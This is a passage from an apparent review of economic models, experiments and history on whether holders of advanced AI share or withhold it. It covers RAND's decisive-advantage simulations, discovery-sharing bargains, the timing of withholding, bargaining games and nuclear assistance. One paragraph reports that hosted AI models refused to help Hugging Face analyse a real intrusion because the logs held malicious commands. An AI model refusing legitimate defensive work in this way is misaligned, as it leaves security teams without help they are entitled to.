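Most of the examples so far compare the results of a single decision, but a lead can grow or shrink for years afterwards, and followers can respond. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) asks when an early lead in AI would allow one economy to pull away from another. A leader has a decisive economic advantage when economic feedback widens its lead until a follower can no longer catch up. Such a leader would be much richer than its rivals, but unlike the holder of a decisive strategic advantage, it might not be able to defeat them in a war.

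### How a lead can feed on itself

In Sytsma's model, a leading bloc of countries competes with a following one, and AI can do any work that people can do. Three gaps separate the blocs: x in AI quality, z in how widely their economies use AI, and h in the hardware to run it. Each gap is the logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of zero means the two are equal, and doubling a gap squares the ratio, so a lead of 1.5 times becomes 2.25 times.

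The leader starts with a temporary boost to all three. Once that has faded, the gaps change each year as follows, where y is the gap in income:

**Change in x = ax + β × (the smaller of z and h)**

**Change in z = bz + ρx − τ × (the amount by which z exceeds h, if any)**

**Change in h = ch + μy**

The numbers a, b and c describe how each gap changes by itself. If a is −0.2, the follower's imitation closes about 18% of the technology gap each year. If a is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster, so the gap widens even without help from the rest of the economy. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion.

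The Greek letters link the gaps. β measures how much the leader learns from the use of its AI. The leader can learn only from AI it has the hardware to run. ρ measures how strongly better technology increases use, τ how strongly a hardware shortage limits use, and μ how much extra income goes into hardware.

What makes a lead widen depends on whether hardware limits deployment and on how quickly investment responds to higher productivity, which gives four cases.

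| | Enough hardware | Hardware limits deployment |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast investment** | The lead widens if technology and deployment strengthen each other faster than the two gaps close | The lead widens if income buys hardware, and hardware allows learning, faster than the gaps close |
| **Slow investment** | The same condition applies, but income responds later | The same loop operates, and delays in investment also affect whether the lead widens |

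With enough hardware, the gaps close if a + b is negative and ab is greater than βρ. Suppose a and b are both −0.2, so ab is 0.04, and the leader is 1.5 times ahead in both technology and deployment. If investment is fast, the leader's income starts at 2.25 times the follower's. After seven years, that lead falls to about 1.5 times if β and ρ are both 0.1 (βρ = 0.01), but grows to about 5 times if both are 0.3 (βρ = 0.09). Neither case involves an intelligence explosion. Faster imitation could still reverse the second result. If a were −0.5, ab would be 0.10 and the gaps would close.

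A shortage of hardware slows the leader but can also protect its lead, because a richer leader can buy more hardware. With fast investment, the lead widens if βμ is greater than a(c + μ). If a and c are both −0.2 and μ is 0.1, the lead widens for any β above 0.2. If μ is 0.01, β would have to be above 3.8, nearly four times the highest value Sytsma considers. Sytsma's range for μ runs from 0.003, which he links to current spending on AI infrastructure, to 0.1, which he links to a mobilisation on the scale of a major war.

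### How often the leader ended up 100 times richer

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing nearly all of the model's numbers at random from wide ranges. In about 51% of them, the leader became 100 times richer than the follower. At that point, a leader spending a tenth of its income on hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire income. The table shows the share of runs that reached this level, by how long the initial boost lasted at full strength.

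| Length of initial boost | Fast investment | Slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

In another 21% of runs, the gaps tended to close. In the remaining 28%, they tended to widen, but slowly enough that the leader was only about 30% richer on average after 20 years.

These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. Technology gaps widened by themselves in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold difference. Sytsma drew the parameter *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it would have been positive in about five-eighths of all runs. This implies that roughly 78% of the runs with an intelligence explosion reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. The upper limit of 0.50 is based on estimates of how much AI could speed up software research,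 and it assumes that half of software progress matters and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a lead.

The weakest assumption is that feedback stays equally strong however large the gap becomes. If a is 0.3, a 10% technology lead becomes a 100-fold lead in about 13 years, and after 20 years the leader's technology is about 50 quadrillion times better. Long before then, the leader would run short of something, or the follower would have a great deal to copy. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap could settle at a very large but finite size. The simulations can't show whether that size is 3-fold or 300-fold, a difference that would matter greatly to a follower.

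### Early and late attempts to stop the leader

Sytsma also reran the simulations that had reached a 100-fold gap, but had the follower act once the leader was five times richer. In what Sytsma calls full-stack denial, the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains, which slows the leader's research and deployment. In ecosystem containment, the follower tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each policy prevented a 100-fold gap.

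| Policy | Intelligence explosion? | Weak version | Medium version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Yes | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Full-stack denial | No | 30% | 68% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Yes | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | No | 10% | 15% | 19% |

During an intelligence explosion, strong denial worked about 25% of the time if it began early, but its success rate fell quickly as the gap grew. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than strength. That conclusion fits the runs with an intelligence explosion better than the runs without one. In the runs without one, strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points, and strengthening a late intervention raised its success rate from 30% to 93%. There were only about 80 runs of this kind.

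If rivals understood these results, they would have reason to cut off a leader's supplies while the gap was still small. This increases the value of "retaliation avoided" to the leader, which might share some of its AI to keep the owners of foreign chip factories cooperative if it needs those factories. The containment results, however, weaken the case for including foreign users, because if losing foreign markets hardly slows a leader during an intelligence explosion, those users can't be contributing much to its lead.

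### What the equations imply for access

In Sytsma's model, the leader doesn't choose whether to share its AI. Each bloc uses its own AI in its own economy, the two don't trade AI services, and the follower catches up at a fixed rate. Still, the equations suggest when sharing access would strengthen or weaken a leader.

Wide deployment helps a leader learn from use only if the leader receives the data from that use. Suppose the leader's economy generates 10 units of use with the leader's AI, and the follower generates 4 with its own, worse model. The leader then learns from 6 more units than the follower. If the follower instead buys hosted access and generates 8 units with the better model, the leader learns from all 18 and the follower from none. If the leader releases the weights, and the follower still generates 8 units but keeps the data, the leader's advantage shrinks to 2 units.

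Hosted access also makes the follower richer, and the follower could spend the extra money on hardware. If Goldstein and Salib are right that developers now learn little from ordinary use, β is small and the leader loses little by keeping foreign users out. Sytsma sampled β between 0 and 1 because there was no evidence to narrow the range.

Withholding access, by contrast, gains the leader little if the follower would catch up quickly anyway. Suppose the leader's AI is twice as good as the follower's, and the gap closes at a rate of 0.30 a year if the leader sells access. After five years the leader is 17% ahead. If refusing access only slows the rate to 0.25, because the follower can learn from published research and other suppliers, the leader is 22% ahead, a small gain for giving up five years of fees. If refusing access slows the rate to 0.05, the leader is still 72% ahead. The leader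 therefore needs to know how much of the follower's progress depends on the access the leader controls.

When a lead compounds, the leader gives up the most by sharing early. In Sytsma's equations, halving all the gaps at the start also halves them 20 years later, which turns a 100-fold lead into a 10-fold one. A leader that expected an intelligence explosion would have good reason to withhold its best system at first, even if it planned to share generously later.

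### Sharing discoveries in return for restraint

*The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), models a bargain in which the leader chooses some of its AI discoveries to share and the laggard stops trying to build the most dangerous kind of AI. The bargain resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which nuclear powers promised civilian technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons.

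In each period, two states each decide whether to do research. Research costs 1 and may produce a discovery, but it may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery new to both states might be transformative AI, which ends the race. The winner then gains in every later period, and the loser loses. Ordinary discoveries are useful too. The leader gets the full value of a discovery that only it has made, and the two states split the value of one they both have.

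Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the agreement, both go back to racing as they would have without it. The bargain guarantees that the leader finishes first. The laggard gets discoveries without paying for research or repeating the leader's mistakes, and both states suffer fewer accidents.

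Whether they agree depends on the size of the gap. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a state that does research has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, and each new discovery at the frontier has a 10% chance of being transformative. An ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 a period, the winner of the race gains 1 a period, and the loser loses 4. The table shows each side's expected payoff, excluding what it gets from discoveries it already has. The leader's figures apply when it has made an ordinary discovery and has to decide whether to share.

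| Discoveries behind | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard accepts | Laggard races | Leader shares | Leader refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −2.4 | 1.7 | 35.3 | 32.2 |
| 2 | 24% | −2.4 | −4.7 | 35.3 | 34.5 |
| 3 | 17% | −2.4 | −8.2 | 35.3 | 35.8 |

In Stafford and Trager's model, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. When the laggard is three behind, the leader has too little to fear and stops sharing. The leader shares and the laggard refrains from racing only when the gap is two, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. The leader in Camacho and colleagues' model could also favour a strong laggard over a weak one, but for military reasons.

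Raising the stakes can make agreement easier. If the loser lost only 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard would accept the bargain at any gap, but the leader would never offer it, because losing would no longer be bad enough to make the bargain worthwhile. The gap also doesn't always need an upper limit. When ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up on its own. When accidents are harmful enough, the leader may keep sharing with a very distant laggard just to stop it from causing them.

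The bargain may offer the laggard very little. The laggard gets −2.4 from it, but would get zero if both states stopped research for good, so it would prefer a joint halt. It accepts the bargain only because a race would be worse. The leader gains far more from the bargain and would have little interest in a halt.

### Why knowledge can work where money fails

The leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out of the race. A single large payment fails because the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Regular payments are also a problem, because the laggard falls further behind while it does no research.

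Suppose the laggard would have no hope of winning once it was five discoveries behind. The leader would then have no reason to keep paying it. At four behind, the laggard knows that the payments will end after one more discovery, so it may do better to race while it still has a chance. If the leader expects this, it has no reason to pay at four behind either, and the same reasoning applies at three and then at two. Sharing discoveries keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can always go back to racing if the leader stops.

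Payments unravel in this way when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably far off. When discoveries are rare, the payments last long enough for the laggard to accept them. Stafford and Trager also find cases in which payments work and sharing knowledge doesn't.

Hosted access probably belongs with the payments. Stafford and Trager mention that a leader might let the laggard use its technology without explaining how it works, but do not model this. A laggard that only used the leader's system would learn little about building one, so its threat to race would weaken each year. The leader's control over hosted access and ability to withdraw it thus make it safe for the leader but less convincing as a long-term promise. A laggard that understood this would ask for training methods, chips or a place for its scientists in the leader's laboratory.

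### Cheating that the other side can't see

The bargain can survive even if one side cannot monitor the other. A laggard that does research in secret would have to fund it, hide any useful results, and risk an accident that would reveal it. Since the laggard already receives the leader's older discoveries, the extra chance of winning may not justify the expense and risk, especially if transformative AI is far away. In other cases secret research is worthwhile, and a leader that expects the laggard to do it won't share at all.

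The leader might also hide its discoveries. The laggard then can't demand a discovery each time the leader makes a new one, but it can demand them on a fixed schedule. This works in some cases, but a run of bad luck can leave the leader with nothing new to hand over when a discovery is due. The laggard can't tell whether the leader is cheating, and the race resumes.

Stafford and Trager test secrecy about research and secrecy about results separately, but real AI programmes could hide both. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that the longer two firms can hide their internal capabilities from each other, the harder it is to sustain restraint between them, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

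The assumption most likely to fail is that neither state can tell when the race is about to end. In the model, each new discovery at the frontier has the same chance of being the transformative one. If both states knew that the next discovery would be transformative, a laggard two discoveries behind would have almost no chance of winning, and the leader could safely stop sharing. The laggard would foresee this and start racing earlier, and the bargain could unravel just as payments do. In AI, both sides might see the end coming, since developers can measure how much of their research their models already do.

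Stafford and Trager also assume that technology the leader has tested causes no accidents in the laggard's hands. That may be too optimistic for a system that the laggard adapts to its own army or power grid. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) presents a related model in which, when rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Sharing enough to close the gap completely could therefore create a danger that a constant gap would avoid.

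### Whom withholding delays

When a company withholds an AI model from everybody, it delays some people more than others. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, considers a model useful for both attack and defence, such as one that finds flaws in software. Foreign intelligence agencies and organised criminals may be able to steal it, distil it or get a similar one elsewhere. A hospital's security team or the volunteers who maintain a free software library have fewer options.

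Commey assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ a year. The chance that it still has none after t years is then e^(−λt). Public release gives everyone the model immediately, so it raises a group's chance of having access after t years by e^(−λt). In Commey's baseline, λ is 0.95 for capable adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so they wait about 13 and 17 months on average.

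| Time since the decision | Adversaries with a substitute | Defenders with a substitute | Added by release: adversaries | Added by release: defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 21% | 16% | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 1 year | 61% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 3 years | 94% | 88% | 0.06 | 0.12 |

After one year, release has raised adversaries' chance of access by about 0.39 and defenders' by 0.50. Defenders also gain more if we count all future access and give later years less weight. At Commey's discount rate of 0.35, release adds 1/(λ + 0.35) discounted years of access, which is 0.77 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders.

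If a capable adversary with the model would do an expected $100 million of damage in a year's time, the holder should count only about $39 million of that as added threat.

These figures don't show that release is the better policy. If the model is more than about 1.3 times as useful to an adversary as to a defender, release adds more usable capability to the adversary after one year. Adversaries also gain more if defenders are the ones who find substitutes faster. With substitution rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 0.82 to adversaries' chance of access and 0.22 to defenders'. Opportunistic attackers, a third group, have little skill and almost no other way to get a comparable model, so release adds nearly 1 to their chance of access.

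Even if experts can remove built-in safeguards, the safeguards may still stop many of these less skilled attackers. But safeguards also get in the way of defenders, who can have an account with the best hosted model and still be unable to use it when they most need it. When the AI company Hugging Face investigated an intrusion into its systems in July 2026, commercial hosted models refused to analyse the attack because the records contained real malicious commands. The company finished the work with GLM 5.2, which it ran on its own computers.

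### When a head start for defenders works

A company can also give the model to selected defenders before it releases it to everyone. This helps only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate of μ a year and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of success is:

**μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))**

Here λ is the adversaries' rate, and μ and τ have different meanings than in Sytsma's model. Without a time limit, the fraction would be the chance that the defenders finish before the adversaries find a substitute. The rest of the formula accounts for the public release.

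In Commey's baseline, defenders take about five months on average, so μ is 2.5. A head start then succeeds 42% of the time if it lasts three months, 60% if it lasts six months and 70% if it lasts a year. Even an unlimited head start would succeed only 72% of the time. If defenders took two years on average and adversaries needed three months, a one-year head start would succeed only 11% of the time. A company could raise these chances by paying for engineers to install patches, which might do more good than another six months of secrecy.

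The defenders who get early access also have to protect enough of the systems at risk. If a company gives its model to 50 large banks, small hospitals gain nothing from the head start unless the banks' patches reach them too.

Commey compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards are best for society in 44% of them, a head start for defenders in 31%, hosted or otherwise controlled access in 18%, and open weights with few restrictions in 7%. Controlled access is best in 3% of cases when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38% when it is in the highest. The percentages also depend on how widely the assumptions vary. Controlled access is best in 8% of cases with narrow ranges and 32% with wide ones.

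All of this depends on acquisition rates that nobody has measured. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models trailed comparable closed ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity. Commey points out that this lag does not show how soon a particular criminal group or hospital could use such a model.

The assumption that groups find substitutes independently is also doubtful, because a foreign company's open release would reach everyone at once. Suppose such a release arrives at a rate of 0.70 a year, and adversaries can also steal a model at a rate of 0.25. The overall rates are still 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. But after a year, the chance that adversaries have a substitute and defenders don't is only 11%, compared with 30% if the two groups find substitutes independently. In Commey's full model, harm rises faster as the adversaries'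 advantage grows, so assuming independence makes withholding look worse than it would be with shared releases.

### When a company restricts too much or too little

Commey compares policies by what is best for society, but a company decides by its profit minus the share of any harm it has to pay for. Controlled access brings in fees and usage data and keeps customers dependent, whether or not it delays attackers. A company may therefore withhold a model for commercial reasons when society would be safer with a release. It may also release a model that society would want withheld, because free weights can undercut a competitor's product, set a technical standard or draw developers to the company's other services.

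The table gives an invented example of each mistake. The figures are the changes that release would cause, in millions of dollars. The company pays for a tenth of any harm from misuse.

| | Company withholds too much | Company releases too much |
|---|---|---|
| Company's profit | −30 | +30 |
| Benefit to everyone else | +60 | +20 |
| Harm from misuse | −20 | −80 |
| **Net effect on the company** | **−32** | **+22** |
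| **Net effect on society** | **+10** | **−30** |

If the company had to pay for more than 37.5% of the harm, it would correctly withhold in the right-hand column. In the left-hand column, higher liability would only give it more reason to withhold. To get it to release, somebody would have to pay it more than $32 million of the $60 million that others would gain. That would be hard to arrange if the gains were spread over thousands of hospitals and software projects that had never dealt with the company.

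## Experiments, simulations and interviews

The formal models assume that each side works out what it stands to gain and acts on it. Bargaining experiments with real money test part of that assumption and give some idea of how a holder might treat people who can no longer help or harm it.

### Bargaining with and without a veto

In the ultimatum game, one player receives a sum of money, such as $10, and proposes how to divide it with a stranger. If the stranger refuses, both get nothing. The dictator game is the same, except that the stranger cannot refuse. If both players cared only about money, the first player would give almost nothing in either game, because even in the ultimatum game the stranger would accept a cent.

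*Fairness in simple bargaining experiments* (Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues, 1994) compared the ultimatum and dictator games. About half of the ultimatum players offered an even split. Dictators gave significantly less. According to *Dictator game giving* (Bolton, Katok and Zwick, 1998), 79% of the dictators in that study who had $10 left the stranger something, most often $3, and about a fifth left half.

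Later experiments fit this pattern. *Social preferences across different populations*, a meta-analysis, combines 96 results from the ultimatum game and 144 from the dictator game. The average offer was 41.5% of the money in the ultimatum game and 25.3% in the dictator game, so strangers without a veto were offered about three-fifths as much as strangers with one. Both averages are close to those in earlier meta-analyses of each game, including Christoph Engel's 2011 analysis of dictator games.

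Self-interest probably explains much of what people offer in the ultimatum game. Most strangers refuse offers of 20% or less, so a player who offers $2 out of $10 earns less than $4 on average, while one who offers $4 keeps $6 if the stranger accepts. Refusals are fairly common even at the offers people actually make, averaging 16% across 75 results in Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003).

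Outsiders have a similar veto over an AI holder when they can withhold or disrupt things such as work, taxes or public order. The difference in results between the games suggests that outsiders who lost this leverage would receive much less, but still something.

The gap between ultimatum offers and dictator gifts is widest in rich countries. For the most developed country in the data, the meta-analysis predicts an ultimatum offer of 38% and a dictator gift of 21%. For the least developed, the figures are 42% and 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. Part of this contrast may arise because researchers in rich countries more often use laboratories, where dictators give about six percentage points less.

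### How firm the generosity is

The right to refuse seems to help only if refusing hurts the other side. Bolton and Zwick showed this in 1995 with the impunity game. One player chose between splitting $4 evenly with a stranger and an uneven split that left the stranger between 20 cents and $1.80. The stranger could refuse the uneven split, but the first player kept the larger share anyway. In the last five of ten rounds, every first player chose the uneven split. A country that can turn down a holder's hosted service, but has nothing else to bargain with, is in much the same position as the strangers.

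However, these players may not have been meaner than ordinary dictators. Over five rounds, the uneven splits left the strangers $5 out of $20, or 25%, which is about what dictators usually give. In a later experiment, Bolton and colleagues found that dictators decide how much to give out of the whole session's money, not game by game. Dictators with several recipients also made little effort to treat them equally. If holders behave like this, they may set aside a fixed amount for generosity and spend it on a few favoured outsiders.

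Dictators also give less when they feel they have earned their position. In *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991) let the highest scorers on a current-affairs quiz decide the split, and these winners gave significantly less than players given the role by chance. A company that has spent billions of dollars building a model is likely to feel that it has earned its position too.

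In another version, Hoffman and colleagues used sealed envelopes so that nobody, including the experimenters, could know what any dictator gave. Two-thirds of the 36 dictators gave nothing, and only two gave half. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that people give mainly because of what others might think or do. Bolton and colleagues tested this directly and found no sign that being watched by the experimenter affected giving. They attributed the differences between studies to context, including how the instructions described the task. Under either explanation, modest changes in circumstances can remove much of the generosity.

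Most of these experiments also leave out the possibility that a powerful holder could take what outsiders already have. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a database of replications, describes a 2014 reanalysis of Engel's data by Zhang and Ortmann. They confirmed most of Engel's results but found that letting dictators also take money from the other player makes a substantial difference.

Dictators in the 2017 meta-analysis had only $19 to divide on average and never more than $110. Within that range, the amount had no significant effect on the share they gave. But when Bechler, Green and Myerson varied the sum widely in *Proportion offered in the dictator and ultimatum games decreases with amount*, people offered a smaller share of larger sums in both games. *Stake size effects in ultimatum game and dictator game offers*, by Rotella, Larney and Barclay, describes earlier results as conflicting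 and many of the studies as too small to settle the question.

The fact that students gave away a quarter of $10 is therefore no reason to expect an AI company to give away a quarter of its profits. The students were dividing a windfall that belonged to no shareholders, and the recipient could not use the money to compete with them or attack them. The comparison between the games applies better to AI companies, since the same kind of people gave less when the other side had no veto.

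### A race between safe and unsafe development

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tried to reproduce the pressures of an AI race. They recruited people online, paired them up and asked each to play a company developing a technology, then analysed the choices of 338 players.

In each round, each player chose safe or unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe development moved a player forward one step, and unsafe development one and a half. Unsafe development also immediately earned 2.4 points against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for safe development. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared them.

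But a winner could lose everything, including the points from earlier rounds. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner who had chosen unsafe in a third of the rounds and faced a maximum of 90% had a 30% chance of losing everything. Players who lost the race did not face this risk.

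The table applies these rules to a race of nine rounds, the average length, and gives one player's expected points.

| Choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once, against a rival who is always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always unsafe, against a rival who is always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both players always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

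At the two higher risk levels, both players do much better if both always play safe than if both always play unsafe. But a single unsafe round adds only a ninth of the maximum risk and puts a player half a step ahead, which is enough to win the whole prize from a rival that stays safe. The rival then gets about 9 points unless it catches up by playing an unsafe round too.

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that people with a greater taste for risk would choose the unsafe option more often. The data supported neither prediction. Players often chose the unsafe option at every level of risk, including 90%.

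Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players responded to their rivals. When the race was level and a player had just played safe, the odds that the player's next choice would be unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival's last choice had been unsafe. Players who began with an unsafe choice also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step of a player's lead reduced that player's odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That estimate is only just statistically significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out the player's first choice. For a player who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, the estimate is that a lead made another unsafe choice slightly more likely.

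This game tests whether players choose safe or unsafe speed. It can't test whether a leader would share or withhold technology, because both players have the same technology and the leader has nothing to license, sell or refuse. People's readiness to match a rival's unsafe move makes it plausible that they would also respond to a refusal of access by refusing access in return, but testing that would require letting the leader sell the follower part of its lead. A risk in the game can harm only the player who takes it, whereas an AI accident could also harm rivals and bystanders. The prize also goes to anyone half a step ahead, so the game resembles an AI race only if a small lead decides the outcome.

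### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues repeated the game with seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Fernández Domingos and Han both worked on the new study, which compares 60 sequences of play from each model with 340 from the original human players.

People chose the unsafe option in 56% of the first five rounds, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano did so in 54%. The other models were further from the human rate. The figure was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, and from 73% to 83% for Google's three Gemini models.

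People also varied much more than repeated runs of the same model did. Pham and colleagues used a program to group similar sequences of moves and found eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fell into two and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. A model's average can therefore match that of people even when their behaviour is quite different.

The models also reacted to different things. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of the next choice for people and for Claude Sonnet 5. For GPT-5-nano, it predicted almost nothing, and the model's own position in the race predicted much more. Claude Opus 5 mostly followed the level of risk, choosing unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was high. In the table, joint unsafe play yields slightly more than joint safety at 10% and far less at 90%,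 so Opus 5's choices fit these payoffs better than people's did.

When Pham and colleagues used a sentence in the prompt to describe the company's executive as risk-seeking instead of cautious, the share of unsafe choices rose by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In people, the appetite for risk measured before the game had almost no relation to how they played. Language models are therefore poor stand-ins for executives in a simulated race, because the result may depend mostly on how the experimenter describes the executives. If companies or governments ever let AI systems make such decisions in a real race, whoever writes the instructions could largely determine how aggressive the system is.

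It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a comprehension test to an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it correctly worked out how a round had changed the race only 22% of the time and expected earnings only 17% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may do much better, though five of them are small or fast versions rather than their makers' strongest. Neither these models nor the human players could offer a rival access to anything.

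### What AI researchers expect companies to do

Interviews come closer to the question of access, because researchers can ask people in the field what they expect. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025, about AI that can do AI research. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. Several of the estimates in earlier sections come from these interviews.

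Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to reserve more and more of the most advanced coding and research systems for their own use. Answers were more divided on whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on factors such as the company's culture or what the government did.

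The table shows how many of the 25 interviews included each reason. The same person could give reasons on both sides.

| Expected outcome | Reason | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Keep internal | Release would help competitors | 12 |
| Keep internal | Compute is worth more in the company's own research | 10 |
| Keep internal | Others could copy or misuse the model | 6 |
| Release | The company needs revenue and investment | 10 |
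| Release | The government would step in | 7 |
| Release | The company's business model or culture favours openness | 6 |
| Release | Outsiders know their own fields better | 4 |
| Release | Secrets would leak anyway | 3 |

These are largely the considerations economic theory would suggest. The startup founder who stressed how much money labs have to raise also thought people overestimate how likely labs are to keep their models secret, because labs want to beat each other and "holding a model back is expensive". A researcher at a leading company saw "vast incentives" for AI companies to trade with the rest of the world, because they know much less than others do about every field other than their own.

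Government intervention might not lead to public access, because a company forced to open its model to the state could still refuse everyone else. One interviewee predicted that the FBI would raid a company that kept such a system to itself, and others expected officials to demand transparency, tests or access for government agencies.

The counts show which arguments came up, not how strong they are or how likely either outcome is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, about 86% of whom did not take part, and found ten of the 25 participants through professional contacts and recommendations. One researcher alone sorted the reasons into categories, and an AI model, Claude, classified each person's overall position from the transcripts.

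The interviewees also have interests of their own. Employees of an AI company may gain if investors believe that its research tools are too valuable to sell, and some of the more sceptical participants said that labs have an incentive to exaggerate what their systems can do. Academics may have the opposite incentive, since one said that raising such ideas at a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Few of the interviewees would decide on releases themselves, because executives and boards do that under pressure from investors and governments. The interviews also took place about a year before OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra for its own use and then sold it, an outcome that a choice between internal use and public release doesn't capture.

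## The historical record: when earlier technologies were shared

Researchers can only predict what holders of advanced AI will do, but governments have already faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. Several helped other countries work towards a bomb that might one day threaten the helper. In *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) used statistics to find out which states gave this help and to whom.

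### Which states helped others towards a bomb

Kroenig studied sensitive nuclear assistance, which means help designing or building a weapon, a significant supply of weapons-grade uranium or plutonium, or help building a plant that can make either. Power stations, research reactors and missiles don't count. For the years 1951 to 2000, Kroenig paired every state able to give such help with every state that had no nuclear weapons, and tested which features of a pair made help more likely. A companion paper, *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009), lists 12 recipients, with at least two sources for each.

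| Supplier | Recipients |
|---|---|
| France | Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan, Egypt |
| China | Pakistan, Iran, Algeria |
| Pakistan | Iran, Libya, North Korea |
| Soviet Union | China |
| Italy | Iraq |
| Germany | Brazil |

The United States is missing from the list of suppliers, which fits Kroenig's best-known finding, that a state was less likely to help a country over which it could project military power. Kroenig (2010), in a talk also called *Exporting the Bomb*, defines this as the ability to put troops on the ground there. When a country gets a bomb, a state that could have invaded it loses important advantages that a state too weak to invade never had. The stronger state can no longer invade or make believable threats, and its offers of protection lose value because the country has less need of them.

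The second finding is that a common enemy made help more likely. France helped Israel from 1959 to 1965, when both were hostile to Nasser's Egypt, which was meddling in French Algeria. China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs, partly out of concern about India. In the six-term rule for inclusion, a common enemy can make the added-threat term negative.

States that depended on a superpower for protection gave less nuclear help, because the superpower could punish them. According to Good Authority's summary of the study, *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (2008), members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also helped less, and economic motives seemed to matter little. Suppliers might still take money, but IGERT's *Understanding Why Nuclear States Provide Sensitive Nuclear Assistance*, a note from the programme that trained Kroenig, adds that states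 did not sell when a sale would undermine their own security.

If AI follows the same pattern, the strongest military power will be the least willing to share AI that others could use to deter it, even with friendly countries. A weaker holder might share the same system to constrain that power. The pattern applies less to AI for medicine or accounting, which does little to stop an invasion.

The Soviet Union's help to China shows how quickly the threat term can change. From 1958 to 1960, Moscow supplied China with key parts for enrichment and reprocessing plants, partly because it feared an American attack on the Chinese mainland. It then stopped, but China tested a bomb in 1964, and by 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on their border. Kroenig's first finding seems to predict that the Soviet Union, with a large army next door, would never have helped.

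### How far the findings can be trusted

In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig estimates that sensitive nuclear help raised a country's risk of acquiring nuclear weapons by more than 700%, or by 338% among countries that already had a weapons programme. But only nine countries acquired the bomb between 1945 and 2000, and only three of those (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received such help. Dropping any one of the three did not change the result. Kroenig also compared recipients with similar countries that got no help, matching them on wealth, rivalries, alliances and other measures. But no measure captures how badly a government wanted a bomb, and the most determined governments probably also looked hardest for a supplier.

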